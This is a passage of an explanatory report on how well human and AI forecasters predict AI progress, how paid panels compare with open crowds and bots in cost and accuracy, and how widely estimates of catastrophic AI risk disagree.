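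Expecting little change is usually a good habit. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change, and even the median forecast didn't beat a rule that extended the current trend. The habit becomes a problem when the trend is steep. Todd says he made this mistake because he didn't see that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one rising from 10% to 20%. He also set many of his early forecasts halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it. If a whole panel does this, its forecasts will all be biased in the same direction.

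Knowing more about AI improves forecasts only to a point. Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters in 2022. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open math problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a major open math problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

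An open crowd could avoid the status quo problem by attracting AI enthusiasts, and then make the opposite error. A survey by the AI Digest, open to anyone, provides a test. It drew 421 people, mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results:

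| End of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
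| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The enthusiasts weren't too optimistic about AI overall. They overshot on one benchmark, undershot on two, and expected only about half the actual revenue. They most clearly overestimated how much the public would worry. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so optimism doesn't explain the group's accuracy.

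FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between the survey and LEAP. The survey's volunteers expected 40% by the end of 2025. Most LEAP panelists, asked months later and with more information, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026, but the volunteers were much closer to the actual result. This comparison covers only one benchmark, which the two surveys may have described differently. Metaculus's crowd also forecast a FrontierMath question, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved "no", but its threshold and deadline were different.

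People who specialize in AI can also overestimate progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, included numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own scenario, but their finding that it overestimated progress makes the grading more believable. Even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

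None of these samples is large, and the questions within each one are closely linked. A single advance in language models can raise scores on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad together. If the errors on the tournament's four AI questions had a correlation of 0.5, they would contain about as much information as 1.6 independent questions. Forecasts erred in the same direction in 2021, 2022 and 2025, with different forecasters each time, and that pattern is more persuasive than any one contest. But progress was fast throughout, and forecasters who expect rapid progress will look skilled for as long as it continues. These results can't show who would notice first if it slowed.

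### The disagreement about catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophic risk from AI differ far more than the benchmark forecasts do, and there are no outcomes to check them against. Samotsvety, the group that Steinhardt had paid, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with what people want) would take over by 2100. A reader asked why this was ten times Metaculus's estimate of 2% to 2.5%. The 2022 tournament's Superforecasters also gave low estimates of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The tournament's experts gave 3% for extinction.

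Most of the gap is probably a real disagreement, although the two questions differed. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Samotsvety forecast the chance of AI taking control, which might not kill anyone, assuming that no other catastrophe came before highly capable AI. Even with a 10% chance of such an earlier catastrophe, dropping that assumption would lower Samotsvety's figure only from 25% to 22.5%. The difference in definition could matter more, but both forecasts could be right only if fewer than one in eleven AI takeovers killed more than a tenth of humanity.

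Metaculus's figure, which came from a series of questions that also measured catastrophes by the loss of population, was close to the Superforecasters' 2.13%. The outlier was Samotsvety, a small group of selected forecasters, so the disagreement isn't between panels and open crowds.

One side gave Metaculus little weight because anyone can forecast there, and guessed that fewer than 20% of the site's AI forecasters had done even the equivalent of reading one major report on the risk. A commenter on the summary defended the tournament, citing its larger sample and its incentives. Because nobody can wait until 2100 to be paid, the tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, and those who did this best also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. But this scoring measures how well people understand other forecasters, so if the whole group underestimated the risk, the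 most successful participants would be the ones who predicted the underestimate.

Track records don't settle the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many older forecasts were too vague to score, so they are little help.

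The benchmark misses do bear on the part of the risk forecast about when very capable AI will arrive. The Superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labor by 2070. Since they underestimated progress over three years, that figure may well be too low. When asked to assume that AI this capable, or with comparable economic effects, would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, but four times 0.38% is only about 1.5%. Faster timelines alone would leave their estimate far below Samotsvety's, so the main disagreement is over what such systems would do once they existed.

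## Cost, Coverage and the Arrival of AI Forecasters

Anyone can read the Community Prediction for free, but the price of a paid panel is hard to find. Neither Metaculus nor Good Judgment seems to publish its prices. Metaculus asks prospective clients of its Pros to get in touch. Good Judgment sells custom forecasts and a subscription called FutureFirst. Subscribers get all of the company's probability forecasts and can request their own questions.

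### What ten forecasters might cost

Some forecasters' pay is public. In 2025, RAND paid its Pros $200 a month for 8 to 10 hours of work, or $20 to $25 an hour. AI companies now pay far more. A contract on the job site Handshake offered US-based forecasters $105 to $140 an hour for an AI research project. Mercor's *Internal Human Super-Forecasters*, a recruiter's listing for an unnamed AI lab, offered $200 to $400 an hour. Both jobs include helping to develop or evaluate AI models, so these rates show what good forecasters can earn elsewhere, and Metaculus may pay its Pros less.

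Suppose a buyer wants ten forecasters on each of 100 questions, or 1,000 forecasts. If a first forecast takes an hour, including the written reasoning, and each of eleven monthly updates takes 15 minutes, each forecaster spends 3.75 hours a year on each question.

| Hourly rate | One forecast each | With monthly updates for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20–25 (RAND) | $20,000–25,000 | $75,000–94,000 |
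| $105–140 (Handshake) | $105,000–140,000 | $394,000–525,000 |
| $200–400 (Mercor) | $200,000–400,000 | $750,000–1,500,000 |

These figures cover only the forecasters' pay. A client would also pay for project management, writing and resolving the questions, and the provider's profit. Updates make up almost three-quarters of the yearly cost, so someone who needs an answer only once can save a lot by not ordering them.

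Cutting the panel of Pros from ten to five, as on the Labor Hub, halves the total pay. With the invented error figures used earlier for Pros, it raises the expected squared error only from 0.0108 to 0.0124.

A FutureEval season is about the size of this example. In spring 2026, the Pros answered 99 questions, a third of the 297 on which Metaculus scored the bots. Cost is probably one reason the Pros didn't answer the rest.

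### Who pays for a free forecast

Metaculus has to write questions, resolve them, maintain the site and often offer prizes. The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on current events, runs three times a year with a $5,000 prize pool each time. Metaculus planned an average of four new questions a week, or about 70 over a four-month season, which works out to roughly $70 in prizes per question. For an older, grant-funded tournament on long-run trends, Metaculus offered $20,000 for 30 questions, about $670 each, and had Pros forecast alongside the crowd.

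Prizes for bots are larger than the Cup's. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* had an advertised prize pool of $58,000, and three seasons a year with pools of that size would cost $174,000. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also donated money or credits that help Metaculus cover the bots' model and search costs.

Writing a question can be cheap. In an older call for essays, Metaculus paid authors $25 for each forecast question they included. A question written for a client is likely to cost more, since someone has to find out what decision it should inform and choose a data source that will still exist when the question resolves.

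Metaculus also sells commissioned open tournaments and private copies of its platform, and doesn't publish prices for these either. A client that commissions a tournament has a say in what the open crowd forecasts, but the forecasts depend on volunteers taking part. An organization with a private copy uses its own staff as the crowd.

### What each source can cover

Metaculus has resolved more than 11,000 questions, far more than a client could afford to put to a paid panel. But a reader can use only the questions that someone has already posted. A company deciding whether to sign a three-year contract for computing power probably won't find its exact question on a public site, and may not want to post it where competitors can see it.

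| | Open crowd | Paid panel | AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Those on the site | The client's own | The operator's own |
| Privacy | Public | Private if the client wishes | Private if the operator wishes |
| First answer | Whenever enough people forecast | Usually within days | Within 90 minutes in FutureEval |
| Updates | When volunteers return | On an agreed schedule | Whenever the operator reruns the system |
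| Written reasons | Optional comments | Part of the job | Automatic |

All three can forecast numbers as well as yes-or-no events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says most of the company's client work involves several possible outcomes or a continuous range. It also says that even a basic order typically puts 16 or more Superforecasters on each question. Questions open to the crowd have no minimum number of forecasters.

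Conditional forecasts are harder to compare. They estimate how likely one event is if another happens, such as a fall in developer jobs if Congress restricts AI. A client can ask a panel for the probability with and without the restriction. Neither FutureEval's bot tournaments nor ForecastBench uses conditional questions, so their results don't show which source makes the best conditional forecasts.

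### AI forecasters as a third option

A forecasting bot is a program that sends a question to one or more AI models and submits the answer. Metaculus's own bots search the news, then prompt a model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each outcome. They run the prompt five times and combine the results. The best competitors add more research, several models and a final check.

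Bots are very cheap to run. In a survey of bot makers from the autumn 2025 tournament, the top 15 prize winners reported spending about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the lower half of winners, according to Metaculus. At $1.40 per question, ten bots could answer 100 questions for $1,400. Ten people at Handshake's rates would cost at least 75 times as much for a single round. Rerunning one bot every week for a year would cost about $73 per question.

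Building the bot costs extra. Some of the best took less than 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months of full-time work. A buyer can start with a free copy of the code for nostreambot, which finished 11th of 173 bots in the spring tournament. Metaculus also offers clients private bot tournaments, and companies such as Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch specialize in AI forecasting.

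### Six seasons of Pros against bots

Metaculus has compared a team of Pros with a team of the best bots in six seasons. In the table, a negative score means the Pros were more accurate. The range is the 95% confidence interval, which shows roughly how far the score could be off because of the luck of the questions.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
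| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In Q2 2025, the Pros gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, on a geometric average. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%. The summer interval is estimated from the p-value Wilson reports.

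The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 was about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The further improvement in summer was tiny and could easily be luck (p = 0.784). The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally accurate teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The teams may still differ in accuracy, because the interval includes a lead of about six points for either side, and Metaculus would need many more questions to rule out a gap that large.

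In spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, which erased most of the Pros' lead. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51), though Metaculus warned that these samples were small.

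The design was mostly fair. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, and no human could help the bots. But the Pros had three days to forecast and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period.

Individual rankings are less useful because a Pro's score partly reflects teamwork. Each Pro could learn from nine others before the question closed. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

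These results are compatible with the FutureEval leaderboard, where the best AI model was about 16 points behind the Pros. The leaderboard tests models with one simple prompt, whereas the team combines ten of the best bots. A simple Metaculus bot finished second in the bot tournament in Q2 2025, but the best such bot came 18th in spring 2026. Someone who types a question into a chatbot is therefore unlikely to get the team's accuracy.

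Bots have also done well in open contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring Cup, so he isn't neutral, but the leaderboard is public.

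### The ForecastBench dispute

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from Superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, which is stronger evidence of a Superforecaster lead. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the Superforecasters on market questions. In April, the Superforecasters still led clearly on those questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI.

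Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the Superforecasters had last forecast for the benchmark in 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute compares the two groups by adjusting scores for question difficulty. The objection is fair, and the institute had itself warned that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment also complained that the Superforecasters had worked mostly alone, under time pressure and with little updating. It put the average at about eight forecasters per question, half the size of its basic panel. The smaller size alone probably made little difference, because in the invented example, going from eight Pros to sixteen lowers the expected squared error by only 0.001. The lack of teamwork and updating is more serious, since the Good Judgment Project found in a randomized test that teams were more accurate.

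FutureEval avoids most of these problems because its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots, in the same season, and could discuss them. The Pros still scored almost the same as the bots in 2026. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that Pros had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but that statement covered the four seasons through Q2 2025, and results from the two seasons since then don't support it. But Pros aren't Superforecasters, and FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so Good Judgment could still be right about its own panel on questions that take longer to resolve.

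The copying objection matters most to someone buying custom forecasts, because a client's private question has no market price to copy. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A system can score well this way when a question has an active market. Copying can't explain the results on questions about statistical series, which have no market price. In July, 17 systems ranked above the Superforecasters on those questions in the benchmark's preliminary results. Good Judgment replies that AI has a natural advantage on such questions, and that developers now know which data sources the benchmark uses.

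Good Judgment pointed to a Financial Times comparison on US interest-rate decisions as a better test. The AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices, while Good Judgment says Superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they correctly put 100% on a cut when the market was in the low 90s. But moving from 92% to 100% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance of a cut is above 96%, and one correct forecast can't show that it was.

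Good Judgment sells Superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial interest in disputing the result. The institute doesn't appear to have answered the objections one by one, but it promised a new Superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new questions about statistical series and some that ask for a range of values. No results seem to be available yet. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if the Superforecasters work under the same conditions as before.

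### What people still add

The strongest remaining case for a human panel may be the work that supports the forecast, such as writing questions. When Good Judgment tried using AI to write questions, some relied on data that didn't exist and others had ambiguous resolution criteria. Clients also need someone who understands the decision they face. These are good reasons to pay a question writer and a few reviewers, but they don't show that a client needs ten people to estimate the probability.

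Bots make mistakes that a person would probably catch. Some have treated an open question as already resolved and given a near-certain answer. The maker of nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a unit mix-up. Spread over 100 questions, that is 0.8 points each, or three times the summer gap between the two teams. Taking the median of several bots' forecasts limits such damage, and so would a quick human check.

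Bots may underestimate change on AI questions, as humans tend to. The standard prompt for Metaculus's bots includes a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". A separate comparison of Pro and bot scores on AI questions could show whether this hurts the bots' accuracy, but Metaculus doesn't appear to have published one.

People could also improve an AI forecast if their mistakes differ from the AI's. If a panel and a bot team are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two forecasts reduces the expected squared error by a quarter. At a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 5%. The correlation will probably rise as more forecasters use AI. In an experiment with 991 people, an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. Good Judgment recommends combining Superforecasters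 with AI, but the spring FutureEval results don't include a mixed team to test this.

AI is also changing the open crowd. Metaculus lets bots enter some public tournaments, including the 2026 contest it runs with Astral Codex Ten, but leaves their forecasts out of the Community Prediction by default. It can't as easily exclude AI forecasts that people enter as their own. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets anyone compare forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, and read the AI systems' reasoning. Pages like this help readers, but they also make it easier for AI forecasts to influence human ones.
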